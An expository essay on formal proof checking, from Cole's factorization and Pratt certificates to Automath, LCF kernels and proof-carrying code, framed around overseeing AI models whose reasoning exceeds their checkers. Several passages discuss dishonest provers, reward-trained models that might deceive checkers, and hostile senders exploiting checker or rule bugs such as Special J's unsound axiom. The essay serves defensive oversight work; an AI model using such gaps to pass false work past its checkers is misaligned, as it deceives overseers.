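# What formal proof checking teaches about making AI reasoning verifiable by weaker checkers

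## How a weaker checker can verify a stronger reasoner

Formal proof checking uses a computer program to confirm, step by step, that an argument follows from stated axioms by stated rules. Mathematicians and computer scientists have practised it since the late 1960s, mostly on theorems that people had already proved on paper. It now matters for AI too, because AI models produce arguments that the people responsible for the models cannot follow. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, made with the company's model Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes it as about 17 million lines of code with no version for human readers. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann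 Hypothesis*, reports a prose version of some 60,000 pages.

The difficulty also arises outside mathematics. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a model that drafts long legal contracts. To train it, somebody has to judge whether each contract is right, but having a lawyer read every passage costs far too much for a single training label. Researchers call this scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system that does more work, or harder work, than its supervisors can check.

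The prover is the person, program or model that produces an answer and an argument for it, and nobody has to trust it. The checker, which many papers call the "verifier", is the person, program or model that accepts or rejects the argument. A weaker checker could not have found the answer with its own abilities and resources. It can still judge the argument if the prover writes it in a suitable form, so much depends on legibility, which is how easily and reliably a checker can judge whether reasoning is correct.

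### Factors: hard to find, easy to check

In 1644, the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of supposed primes that included 2^67 − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that this number is composite, meaning it is a product of smaller whole numbers, but he did not find the factors, as ProofWiki's *Factors of Mersenne Number M67* notes. Anyone who doubted Lucas had to repeat his calculation.

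The American mathematician Frank Cole found the factors. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, gives an account of the search. Any factor had to leave a remainder of 1 or 1207 on division by 1608, and Cole sifted the first sixteen million whole numbers for one, without result. He then tried to write the number as a difference of two squares, a² − b², which splits at once into (a − b)(a + b). Further restrictions on a led him to the series 1,323,536,760x + 1,160,932,384, and x = 287 worked. The paper ends with the result:

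2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

A reader who only wants to know whether the number is composite can skip everything before that line. Multiplying the factors by hand takes 108 single-digit products and some addition. Finding the smaller factor by trying the primes in order would take more than ten million divisions.

The two factors are a certificate, meaning data that the prover supplies with an answer so that a checker can confirm it without repeating the search. A quick test may not confirm the answer. For example, the last three digits of Cole's factors, 721 and 287, multiply to 206,927, which ends in 927, just as 2^67 − 1 does, but many wrong pairs would also pass this test. In *Automation and Validation*, the mathematical consultant John D. Cook calls such tests consistency checks, which are necessary but not sufficient, and distinguishes them from certificates. Fast tools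 for checking model output often have the same weakness, since they typically certify only narrow aspects of it (*When to Trust the Cheap Check*, 2026).

### Why a prime needs a longer certificate

There is no factor to show as proof that a number is prime. A list of every failed division would prove it, but the list would be as long as the search. Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, found a much shorter proof using a test that goes back to Lucas.

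To show that p is prime, the prover supplies a number x and the prime factors of p − 1. The checker keeps only remainders after division by p and confirms that x^(p−1) leaves remainder 1, while x^((p−1)/q) does not for any prime q that divides p − 1. This means p − 1 is the smallest positive exponent at which a power of x leaves remainder 1. The powers x, x², and so on up to x^(p−1) therefore leave p − 1 different remainders, none of which shares a factor greater than 1 with p. There are only p − 1 nonzero remainders, so these include every positive number smaller than p, and p is prime.

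The catch is that the checker must also know that each q is prime. Every q needs a certificate of its own, and the chain continues down to 2. For 47 it looks like this:

| Prime p | x | p − 1 | What the checker confirms, modulo p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 5 | 2 × 23 | 5^46 ≡ 1, 5^23 ≡ 46, 5^2 ≡ 25 |
| 23 | 5 | 2 × 11 | 5^22 ≡ 1, 5^11 ≡ 22, 5^2 ≡ 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 × 5 | 2^10 ≡ 1, 2^5 ≡ 10, 2^2 ≡ 4 |
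| 5 | 2 | 2 × 2 | 2^4 ≡ 1, 2^2 ≡ 4 |

Pratt proved that the full argument for p never needs more than about 4 log₂ p lines, so its length grows with the number of digits in p rather than with p itself. For a 100-digit prime, the limit is about 1,300 lines. Pratt also showed that checking the argument takes at most roughly 6(log₂ p)² multiplications. For the same prime, that is about 660,000, too many to do by hand but well under a second's work for a modern computer. The prover has the harder job because it must factor p − 1. Cook (2023) notes in *Pratt Primality Certificates* that later certificates, built on elliptic curves, handle large numbers better and keep the same recursive form.

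NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a checker can confirm in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Certificates like Cole's show that "is this number composite?" is in NP, and certificates like Pratt's show the same for "is this number prime?" P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Whether P and NP are the same is an open problem.

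*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a paper on training models against reliable checks, likens the gap between generating and checking to the gap between P and NP. The analogy is fair, but it rests on the unproven conjecture that P and NP differ. Primality testing turned out in 2002 to be in P. Factoring is hard by known methods, but nobody has proved that it has to be. Assumptions of this sort can fail. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had helped uncover weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without saying which cryptography. If finding factors became as easy as multiplying them, Cole's certificate would still be valid, but checkers would have less need of it.

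### What makes an acceptance mean something

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if every true claim in its domain has an argument that it accepts. Either property is easy to get alone. For example, a checker that rejects everything is sound. Pratt proved both properties for the prime certificates by showing that every prime has a certificate and no composite number does. Completeness guarantees only that an argument exists, so the prover may still fail to find it.

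Soundness protects a weak checker from a clever prover because it covers every argument the prover might come up with, including ones the checker's designers never imagined. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* points out that a proof checker cannot be flattered. A human judge may be swayed by a confident tone and offers no guarantee of soundness.

The most general way to get a sound checker is to use formal proofs, which are arguments in an exact artificial language where each step applies one of a fixed list of rules. People or models write formal statements and proofs in a proof assistant, which is software that checks them mechanically. The best-known proof assistants are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. A small part of the proof assistant, called the kernel, makes the final check of whether a proof is valid. Some systems also meet the de Bruijn criterion, which requires that a small separate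 program be able to check their proofs.

An acceptance is still only as reliable as the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for it to mean anything, including software, axioms and definitions. Someone who accepts a Pratt certificate trusts the arithmetic and also Pratt's theorem that such certificates are sound. *Pratt's Primality Certificates* (Wimmer and Noschinski, 2013) proves that theorem in Isabelle, and also proves that every prime has a certificate and bounds the certificate's size. A reader who relies on this proof trusts Isabelle's kernel, on which thousands of other proofs also depend, instead of a page of 1975 mathematics. A 2024 update added a command that checks certificates in bulk and used it on primes from two published cryptographic standards.

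All this assumes a claim with an exact definition, which "this contract is sound" lacks. Chen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle, which the checker can consult but not look inside, and they use interactive proofs, in which the checker puts questions to the prover instead of reading a finished certificate. This cannot work for arbitrary tasks, because an earlier result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that the checker must repeat every judgement if the answer depends on all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore consider only robust tasks, where the answer stays the same even if a small fraction of the judgements change. A dishonest prover must then misreport more than that fraction to make a false answer look right, and checking a random sample will probably catch it. If the fraction is 1 per cent, a sample of 300 has at most about a one in twenty chance of missing every false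 report, and a larger sample lowers that chance.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) made the method more efficient and tested it on a toy problem in which a simple image classifier served as the oracle. The checker queried the classifier a median of about 76 times, whereas computing the largest case directly would take about 67 million queries. The saving depends on repeatedly restoring the prover to a saved earlier state, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. Soundness fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the checker does not restore.

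Human checkers add another source of error, since a person may carry out a good check badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for this by stating its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. Somebody has to measure both rates for each application, which seems realistic only where checks are short and repeated often.

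### A certificate is not a record of thinking

A certificate shows that an answer is right, however the prover found it. A record of thinking, such as the working a language model writes before it answers, is meant to show how the prover got there. The two are easy to confuse because both look like reasoning. Cole's paper contains both, with three pages about the search followed by one line that would certify the result even if everything before it were false.

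Something close to that happened in September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X and wrote that it "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is a 260-digit product of two secret primes, from a list of challenges that the security company RSA published in 1991. Hall (2026) explains in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that a single division confirms the claim. The factorization therefore stands, even though it is much less clear how Lu found it. Lu credited "good old paper and pencil", which Hall considers dubious, and reports conflict on whether Cognition's own AI took part. Hall guesses that Lu tried primes at random until one divided evenly, but that cannot be right either, because there are more than 10^127 primes of 130 digits.

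How the factors were found matters a great deal for other purposes. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that a 2048-bit RSA key, the recommended minimum, would take roughly ten billion times as much effort to break as RSA-260, assuming among other things that factoring methods don't improve. If Lu had a better method, that estimate is too high, and the 130-digit factor can't show whether Lu did. The same is true of RSA-896, a slightly larger challenge number. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring it with Claude and gives the two factors but no method. Anthropic and OpenAI published neither a certificate nor a method for the weaknesses they found, so the public has to take their word.

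People overseeing an AI need an honest record if they suspect that the model guessed, cheated or had some purpose of its own. A certificate is better for checking whether the answer is correct, because an honest record can lead to a wrong answer.

### Four questions about any checked argument

How much a checker's acceptance is worth depends on what the checker has to trust, how long the certificate is, how much work it takes to check, and whether the claim checked is the one intended. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, posted a similar list about a week before the Riemann proof came out. According to Torres, Buzzard asked whether the code compiles and really proves the theorem it names, whether the formal statement of that theorem matches the informal one, and whether the proof depends on a bug in Lean's kernel. Those questions cover trust and meaning, but not the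 length of the certificate or the work of checking it, which determine who is able to do the checking at all.

Cole's factors do well on every count. The checker trusts the rules of multiplication and its own care, the certificate is 21 digits long, and checking it takes one long multiplication. A famous story about the lecture at which Cole presented the result also raises the question of meaning. Cole is supposed to have walked to the board in silence, worked out 2^67, subtracted 1, and then multiplied the two factors to get the same number. Corry's *Hunting Prime Numbers* traces the story to a single unreliable writer, E. T. Bell, so it deserves some caution. In the story, the first calculation is necessary because the multiplication alone would have shown the audience only that some 21-digit number is composite, not that Mersenne's number is.

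The corresponding requirement for formal proofs is a faithful formalization, a formal statement with the same meaning as the informal one. No kernel can check this, because the informal statement is not in the kernel's language. Cook considers it far more likely that someone has proved the wrong thing than that a proof assistant has accepted a bad proof, and gives an example from work on Amazon's drone programme. Some collision-avoidance software came with a formal proof that it worked, but the proof assumed that both aircraft flew at precisely constant velocity and at precisely the same altitude, and Cook notes that such aircraft would not need the software.

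## Automath and the small trusted kernel

Cole's factors and Pratt's certificates each settle only one kind of question. In early 1967 N. G. de Bruijn, a mathematician in Eindhoven in the Netherlands, began to design a format for any mathematical proof. The result was Automath, a family of formal languages with programs to check what people wrote in them. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, describe it as the first such system that worked.

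De Bruijn wanted computers to check proofs and people to find them. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, an essay from around 1990, he compares a program that finds proofs to a professor, who does the harder work but may choose the topics, and a program that checks proofs to a student, who has to cope with whatever the professor teaches. No program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists, but Barendregt and Wiedijk (2005), in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, point out that a program can always decide whether a given formal text proves a given statement.

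### Proofs as objects with types

An Automath text, or "book", is a list of lines, and the program checks each line against the ones above it. An assumption line introduces a variable, as in "let n be a natural number". A primitive line introduces something, such as the number 0 or an axiom, without defining or proving it. A definition line names an expression built from earlier material. Every line also includes the type, or kind, of the thing it introduces. The type of 0, for example, is "natural number".

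De Bruijn's main idea was to treat proofs in the same way, as objects whose types are the statements they prove. A theorem is then a definition line that gives a name, an expression (the proof) and a type (the statement). To suppose that n is greater than 3, the user introduces a variable that stands for a proof of "n is greater than 3". A program that can check types can therefore check proofs too, without having to distinguish them from numbers.

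The expression that makes up a complete proof is a proof term. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. Consider the statement "A implies (B implies A)" and the term "take a, take b, return a", which logicians write as λa:A. λb:B. a. The checker starts with an empty list of assumptions and works from the outside in:

1. The target is an implication and the term begins with "take a", so the checker uses the rule of implication introduction: to prove "X implies Y", assume X and prove Y. It records that a is a proof of A. What remains is to check "take b, return a" against "B implies A".
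2. The same rule applies again. The checker records that b is a proof of B, and what remains is to check "return a" against A.
3. Only the name a is left. The start rule allows a proof to use anything on the list of assumptions. The list has a as a proof of A, and the target is A, so the checker accepts the term.

The checker rejects the term "take a, take b, return b" as a proof of the same statement. The first two steps go through as before. At the third, the list has b as a proof of B, but the target is A, so no rule applies. The checker has rejected only this argument for the statement, which is still true.

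Most proofs also need implication elimination, the rule for using an implication: if f proves "X implies Y" and p proves X, then f applied to p proves Y. Geuvers and Nederpelt give an example about sets. Suppose that u is a proof that the set K is contained in L, and v is a proof that L is contained in M, where all three are subsets of S. "K is contained in L" means that for every x in S, if x belongs to K then x belongs to L. So u is a function that takes an element x and a proof that x is in K, and returns a proof that x is in L. The proof that K is contained in M takes six lines:

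| Name | Expression | Type |
|---|---|---|
| x | (assumed) | element of S |
| z | (assumed) | x is in K |
| d₁ | u applied to x and z | x is in L |
| d₂ | v applied to x and d₁ | x is in M |
| d₃ | take z, return d₂ | if x is in K, then x is in M |
| d₄ | take x, return d₃ | K is contained in M |

To accept d₁, the checker has to replace "K is contained in L" with its definition. It often has to unfold definitions like this to confirm that two expressions mean the same thing, and unfolding the wrong one first can waste a lot of time.

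The names d₁ to d₃ keep the text short. Without them, d₄ would be "take x, take z, return v x (u x z)", which is still manageable. But in a chain of 30 definitions where each uses the previous one twice, writing out the last one in full would produce more than 500 million copies of the first.

### Landau's textbook in Automath

To show that this could work for more than small examples, the project set out in 1968 to translate a whole book, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis* (*Foundations of Analysis*). The book builds the number systems from the natural numbers to the complex numbers in unusual detail. L. S. van Benthem Jutting, the first person to join de Bruijn on the project, translated it. Paulson (2021), in *NG de Bruijn and AUTOMATH*, calls the translation a landmark.

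In *Checking Landau's "Grundlagen" in the Automath System*, van Benthem Jutting (1979) describes translating Landau's book into Automath. Landau wrote in his preface that readers need only know German and be able to think logically. Van Benthem Jutting had to write out that logic too, which took 1,068 lines of axioms and basic results. The full Automath text has 13,433 lines, including two versions of one chapter. The final run, on 18 October 1975, took two hours, including 42 minutes of checking.

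Earlier runs used so much memory that the team had to do them at night. Those runs also showed that bad lines can take longer to check than good ones, because showing that two expressions differ often takes longer than showing that they agree. The program therefore stopped checking a line after a set number of choices and provisionally rejected it. Van Benthem Jutting could then rerun the difficult lines and steer the program's choices by hand. Neither measure put soundness at risk, because the limit could make the program reject a good line but not accept a bad one, and the steering only helped it find a comparison that it still had to carry out.

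The translation exposed steps that Landau had left out. For example, Landau defines the absolute value of a complex number as the square root of a sum of two squares, without remarking that the sum can't be negative. A proof that the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum grew from 87 lines of German to 365 lines of Automath. Part of the trouble was representing a finite list of numbers. Van Benthem Jutting saw three natural ways to do it and picked the one that seemed closest to what Landau meant, but later regretted this because it filled the proofs with irrelevant conversions, which made them harder to read.

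The checker could not help with that choice. In an appendix to the account, D. T. van Daalen leaves it to the user, along with the choice of axioms.

### The de Bruijn factor

De Bruijn expected formal text to be much longer than ordinary mathematics, perhaps by a factor of "10 or 20", but thought that this factor would stay constant from the start of a book to the end. Its constancy matters more than its size, because if the factor grew with every chapter, checking would soon become impractical, however fast the computer was.

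Wiedijk (2000), in *The De Bruijn Factor*, named the ratio of formal to informal length after de Bruijn and measured it in bytes. Since long names and extra spaces inflate a file, Wiedijk also compared compressed versions. The formal Landau is 3.9 times as long as the original, or 3.7 times after compression. Landau left out very little, which keeps these ratios low. For a paper on digital images in Mizar, another proof language, the ratios are 4.6 and 3.1. For four pages of a handbook on continuous lattices, also in Mizar, they are 6.7 and 4.1.

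Van Benthem Jutting's own count of stored formal expressions per German word is a better test of whether the factor is constant. It rises from 3.8 in the first chapter to 6.4 in the fourth, then falls to 5.5 in the fifth. The factor is therefore not quite constant, but the figures show no sign of runaway growth.

When people wrote formal proofs themselves, the labour was a bigger burden than the length of the text. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated in 2005 that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a working week, about ten times as long as writing a good informal version. AI models have since taken over much of that labour, and the texts have become enormous. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 280 lines of Lean for each page of its prose version, going by the reported lengths of both. The Automath version of Landau's 144 pages has about 78 lines per page,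 counting the duplicated chapter once. The comparison is rough because lines of Lean and Automath can hold different amounts, and so can the pages.

### A proof that outlived its checkers

The 1975 run left some doubt about whether the Landau translation was correct, because the checking program had two known shortcomings. Two members of the project, I. Zandleven and A. Kornaat, wrote a new program that represented variables by position instead of by name, so it could not confuse two variables with the same name. In April 1977 the whole book passed again, in about 81 minutes.

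Both programs later became unusable because they were written in an obsolete computer language. In 1992 Wiedijk received the translation on floppy disks, with pieces missing in 15 places, and repaired the files from old printouts. Wiedijk then wrote a third checker because there was no other way to be certain of the repairs. It found one damaged place that Wiedijk had overlooked. The manual, *A Nice and Accurate Checker for the Mathematical Language Automath*, reports that the 1997 version checked the book in 171 seconds on an old Macintosh and in under five seconds on a newer one.

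None of this required anyone to trust the earlier programs, or even to have them. That is the purpose of the de Bruijn criterion, which Barendregt and Wiedijk word as "the possibility of independent checking by a small program". The proof may run to several megabytes, but the checker can be short enough for a mathematician or logician to inspect, because it only has to test whether each step follows one of a few rules. Anyone who still has doubts can use a different checker or write one.

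Rocq, which descends from Automath, works this way. Its users write proofs with tactics, commands that carry out part of a proof automatically. According to the Rocq manual, tactics build a proof term, which the kernel then checks, so users can install complicated tactics from other people without worrying about bugs in them. Lean also checks proof terms. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a separate checker that can verify all of Lean's mathematics library and takes only 20 to 50 per cent longer than the original checker.

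### Milner's alternative: protect the theorems, discard the proofs

Storing complete proofs takes a lot of memory. In 1972 the computer scientist Robin Milner built a proof assistant at Stanford called LCF, short for "Logic for Computable Functions", and its proofs kept filling the computer's memory. The computer could address little more than a megabyte, which dozens of researchers had to share (Paulson 2022, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*).

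For the next version, in Edinburgh, Milner decided to keep the theorems and throw away the proofs. The system has a data type called "theorem", and the programming language allows only a small set of protected functions to create anything of that type. Each function carries out one rule of logic, and other code can call these functions in any order.

To prove "A implies (B implies A)", the user's code first calls the function for assumptions, which returns the theorem "A, assuming A". The function for implication introduction turns this into "B implies A, assuming A". A second call to the same function gives "A implies (B implies A)", with no assumptions left. The rules are the same as before, but they run from the inside out, and only the last theorem needs to remain in memory at the end. Here, the faulty argument starts from "B, assuming B", and the same calls produce "A implies (B implies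 B)", which is a valid theorem but not the one the user wanted.

*50 years of proof assistants* quotes the Edinburgh team as writing that their design "releases us from the need to preserve whole proofs". Isabelle and HOL Light, another proof assistant, both use this design. De Bruijn had misgivings about programs that fill a gap in a proof and then discard the result, which he called "black box systems". He wrote that they might be fast, but they went "slightly against the ethical principles of justification".

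### What each design asks a sceptic to trust

Paulson created Isabelle, so he has a side in this argument, but his comparison is fair to both designs. If a system stores its proofs, a sceptic needs to trust only the logic and their own checker, not the process that produced the proofs. An LCF system needs far less memory but provides no certificate, so the sceptic has to trust its kernel. Paulson observes that proofs have grown as fast as computers, and that even Rocq users rely on tricks to keep their proof terms small.

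The two approaches can be combined. Isabelle can also produce proof terms, and Nipkow and Roßkopf (2021), in *Isabelle's Metalogic*, built a separate checker for them and proved it correct, although it is slow and they had run it only on theories of moderate size. A sceptic can rerun an LCF proof script on another copy of the system, but that copy uses the same kernel. When an AI model produces a proof, stored terms let an outsider check it without running any of the developer's software.

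Neither design makes a proof readable. Paulson distinguishes the proof script, which people write and might hope to follow, from the low-level proof that the rules of logic produce. Both designs guarantee only the low-level proof. To a mathematician who distrusts computers, an independent checker is "a great heap of computer code". Paulson therefore wants scripts that spell out their intermediate claims. One reason is that a wrong definition can then show up as steps that don't follow the expected line of reasoning.

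Paulson also raises the possibility of deliberate fraud, for example by a contractor who tampers with how formulas appear on screen, but designing a proof assistant around such threats seems paranoid to him. That view was reasonable in 2022, when nearly all provers were people with reputations to protect, but it is less reasonable when the prover is a model trained with rewards for getting its proofs accepted.

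### How small the kernels are

*Small, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting* (Färber, 2021) compares the sizes of several checkers and introduces a new one, Kontroli. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a more recent example, a 2026 program for teaching formal arithmetic.

| Checker | Language | Lines of code | Part counted | Date |
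|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | λProlog | 98 | kernel | 2021 |
| Peano Lab | Python | 234 | checker | 2026 |
| Metamath verifier | Python | 308 | whole program | 2021 |
| HOL Light | OCaml | 396 | kernel | 2021 |
| Kontroli | Rust | 642 | kernel | 2021 |
| LF checker | C | 803 | whole program | 2021 |
| Wiedijk's Automath checker | C | 3,048 | whole program | 2021 |
| Dedukti | OCaml | 3,470 | kernel | 2021 |

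The kernels of Lean and Rocq are thousands of lines long because they support richer logics and have to be fast on very large libraries. Carneiro lists several features that Lean's developers added to the kernel for performance, including built-in arithmetic on large numbers, and each added feature could introduce bugs.

These counts are a rough guide to how much there is to trust. Checkers is so short partly because λProlog provides much of the functionality it needs. HOL Light's count of 396 lines excludes another 2,753 that extend OCaml's syntax. Kontroli and Dedukti check proofs in the same logic, and Kontroli is smaller and faster. But Kontroli doesn't verify that the rewriting rules a user adds are safe, so somebody has to establish that separately.

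No count includes the compiler, the operating system or the hardware. De Bruijn saw no way to get an absolute guarantee, but he thought computers were better than people at mechanical checking in every respect.

### Who has the last word

A small checker is useful only if the system relies on its verdict. An audit in 2026 found that Lambda Lab, a sibling of Peano Lab, had reported a successful proof of Peirce's law when it had no valid proof. Several bugs contributed, but the underlying mistake was that the program relied on its tactics, the part that searches for proofs, to determine whether the search had succeeded.

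The developers responded by requiring an independent check of the finished proof term. Peano Lab also keeps its own copy of the original statement and checks the proof against that, because a faulty tactic could otherwise replace the statement with an easier one. According to Peano Lab's documentation, these safeguards allow the developers to add new search methods, including ones that use machine learning, without letting them determine what counts as a theorem. Similarly, the search behind a model's reasoning can be as large and opaque as you like, provided that a small program decides whether to accept the result.

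## Proof-carrying code: programs that arrive with a safety proof

Van Benthem Jutting had no reason to cheat the Automath checker. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, applied proof checking to a case where the prover might be hostile: a computer that has to run a program from a source it can't trust. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, called their method proof-carrying code, because each program arrives with a formal proof that it is safe to run. (The "kernel" in the title is the core of an operating system, not of a proof assistant.)

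A digital signature shows who sent a program but not whether the program is safe. An operating system can check each memory access while the program runs, but this slows the program down. With proof-carrying code, the sender does the hard work of proving that the program is safe, and the receiving computer, or host, checks the proof once.

### From safety policy to accepted program

The method has four steps:

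1. The host publishes a safety policy. This contains a list of logical rules, a statement of what the host guarantees when it starts the program, and a condition generator, which is a program that reads machine code and produces a formula that must hold for the code to be safe.
2. The sender writes the machine code, runs the generator on it and proves the resulting formula by the host's rules. The sender then supplies the code and the proof together.
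3. The host runs the generator on the code it has received, and so computes the formula for itself.
4. A small checker tests whether the proof really proves that formula. If it does, the host can run the code at full speed with no further safety checks.

Necula and Lee give an example in which an operating system keeps a table with one entry for each user. An entry consists of a tag and a data word, each 8 bytes long. A user's program may read both words of its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not 0, and it may not touch any other entry. Before starting the program, the host puts the address of the tag, *a*, in a storage slot of the processor called r0. The data word is therefore at address *a* + 8. The following program adds 1 to the data word if the tag permits it:

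| Step | Instruction | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set r1 to r0 + 8 | |
| 2 | Load the data word from address r0 + 8 into r0 | r0 + 8 is readable |
| 3 | Load the tag from address r1 − 8 into r2 | r1 − 8 is readable |
| 4 | Add 1 to r0 | |
| 5 | If r2 is 0, skip step 6 | |
| 6 | Store r0 at address r1 | r1 is writable |
| 7 | Return | |

The generator works backwards from the last instruction. It adds a requirement for each load or store and an "if" for each branch, and it replaces each slot's name with whatever the program had put there. When it reaches step 1, the formula is entirely in terms of *a*. It requires that *a* + 8 is readable, that (*a* + 8) − 8 is readable, and that if the word at (*a* + 8) − 8 is not 0, then *a* + 8 is writable.

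The host guarantees that *a* and *a* + 8 are readable, and that *a* + 8 is writable if the word at *a* is not 0. The first requirement is one of these guarantees, and the other two follow once the sender has shown that (*a* + 8) − 8 equals *a*. The processor's 64-bit numbers wrap round to 0 after 2^64 − 1, so the rule for this kind of subtraction applies only if *a* is in the valid range, which the host must also guarantee.

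Necula and Lee's checker works by checking types, as Automath did. It was about five pages of C and checked this proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

Suppose a hostile sender deletes step 5, so that the program always writes to the data word. The generator then requires a proof that *a* + 8 is writable unconditionally. The old proof doesn't show this, and no other proof can, because the host's guarantees don't imply it. If the sender instead changes step 4 to add 2, the generator produces the same formula as for the original program, and the old proof still works. The program still satisfies the safety policy, even though it now puts the wrong number in the table.

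### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select which incoming network packets to pass to an application. Filters run inside the operating system and run very often, so both safety and speed matter. The policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and 16 bytes of working memory, and to write only to the working memory. It also banned backward jumps, so a filter could not loop and was guaranteed to finish.

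They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha, a processor of the time:

| Packets accepted | Instructions | Size of file with proof (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

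The proofs were about three times as long as the code. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, at least two thousand times as long as checking it. Necula and Lee used their own theorem prover, which they called "admittedly a toy". It sometimes got stuck until someone added another fact about arithmetic.

They then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. The standard method, the BSD Packet Filter, interpreted each filter one instruction at a time, checking it along the way, and was about ten times slower than the filters with proofs. The filters with proofs also ran about 25 per cent faster than those using software fault isolation, which inserts extra checks into machine code. They were faster, too, than filters written in Modula-3, a language in which the host relies on the compiler to produce safe code.

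Checking a proof takes time at the start, so a filter has to run for a while before it has saved more time than the check took. The TCP filter reached that point after 1,200 packets when compared with the BSD filter, 10,500 with Modula-3 and 28,000 with fault isolation. That network carried roughly 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took under half a minute.

The comparison with fault isolation is the most informative, because both methods started from the same handwritten code and the difference is mostly the time taken by the extra checks. The comparison is not quite exact, since the fault-isolation version could read beyond the end of a packet. The tenfold gap mostly reflects how slow interpreters are, and other researchers were already replacing the interpreter with a compiler.

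The filters were also easy cases because they had no loops. To prove that a loop is safe, the sender needs a loop invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass through the loop. Necula and Lee's prover could not find invariants, so they had to write one themselves for a 39-instruction routine with a loop. The host could still check the proof in 3.6 milliseconds.

### A false rule in Special J

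In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula (1997) writes that the host has to trust only its implementation of the simple checking algorithm and the soundness of its own safety policy. But the policy can be much larger than the checker. In *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, Wu, Appel and Stump (2003) counted about 26,000 trusted lines of code in a later system of Necula's for Java programs. The condition generator accounted for 23,000 lines, proof checking for 1,400, an interpreter for 800, and typing rules, which the system took as axioms, for 700.

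A mistake in the generator or the rules can make the host accept an unsafe program with a formally valid proof. One example is Special J, a Java compiler from Cedilla Systems, where Necula and Lee developed their method for commercial use. League (2002), in *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure*, reported that one of Special J's axioms was faulty and that nobody had noticed for more than three years. Wu and colleagues also describe one of the compiler's typing rules as unsound.

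The fault concerned method calls. Each Java object comes with a table of its methods, the procedures that work on it. To run the method toString on an object x, the machine code looks up toString in x's table and passes x to it. League's example looks up the method in x's table but passes it a different object, y. Special J's types for objects and methods referred to a class, and x and y both belong to the general class Object, but x's method may not be safe to run on y. Suppose x's method reads the address of an array from a certain place in the object and writes to that array, while y has an ordinary integer in that place. The method will treat the integer as an address and write there, so an attacker who chooses the integer can choose which part of memory to overwrite.

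League called this "a major security hole". The fault was in the rules that every such proof could use, so checking the proof more carefully, or with a second checker, would not have closed the hole.

### Deriving the rules from the machine

Princeton computer scientist Andrew Appel wanted to avoid trusting either the generator or the typing rules. His *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001) starts by describing the processor in ordinary logic. A machine state consists of the contents of the processor's storage slots and memory, and each instruction relates one state to the next. For example, an instruction that adds slots 2 and 3 and puts the result in slot 1 relates two states if slot 1 in the second state holds the sum of slots 2 and 3 in the first, and all other contents are the same.

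Appel imposes a safety policy by removing the forbidden steps from this description. If programs may read only addresses 0 to 999, a state in which the program is about to read address 1,000 has no next state, although a real processor would continue. A program is safe if it can never reach a state that has no next state. This definition applies directly to machine code, so the host doesn't need a generator to turn the code into a formula.

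One typing rule is that if x is the address of a pair, then the memory at x holds the pair's first member and the memory at x + 1 holds the second. Earlier systems built rules like this into the checker, and if anybody proved them sound, they did so on paper, often for a simplified version. In the foundational system, a type is a set of values, and the sender has to prove each rule as a theorem from the definitions of those sets and of the machine. A sender could not use Special J's faulty rule, because they could not prove it.

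Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, set out to build the smallest useful checker for such proofs. It handles programs for Sparc processors, and its trusted base has 2,668 lines, about a tenth of the count for Necula's system:

| Component | Lines |
|---|---|
| Proof-checking program, in C | 803 |
| Axioms and definitions of logic | 135 |
| Axioms and definitions of arithmetic | 160 |
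| How Sparc instructions are encoded | 460 |
| What Sparc instructions do | 1,005 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |

A hostile sender could study a copy of the checker, find a bug and design a false proof to exploit it. To reduce this risk, Appel and colleagues used no library code and only two operating-system calls, one to read the input and one to quit. The C program compiles to about 3,900 machine instructions, so a determined sceptic could read those too rather than trust the compiler.

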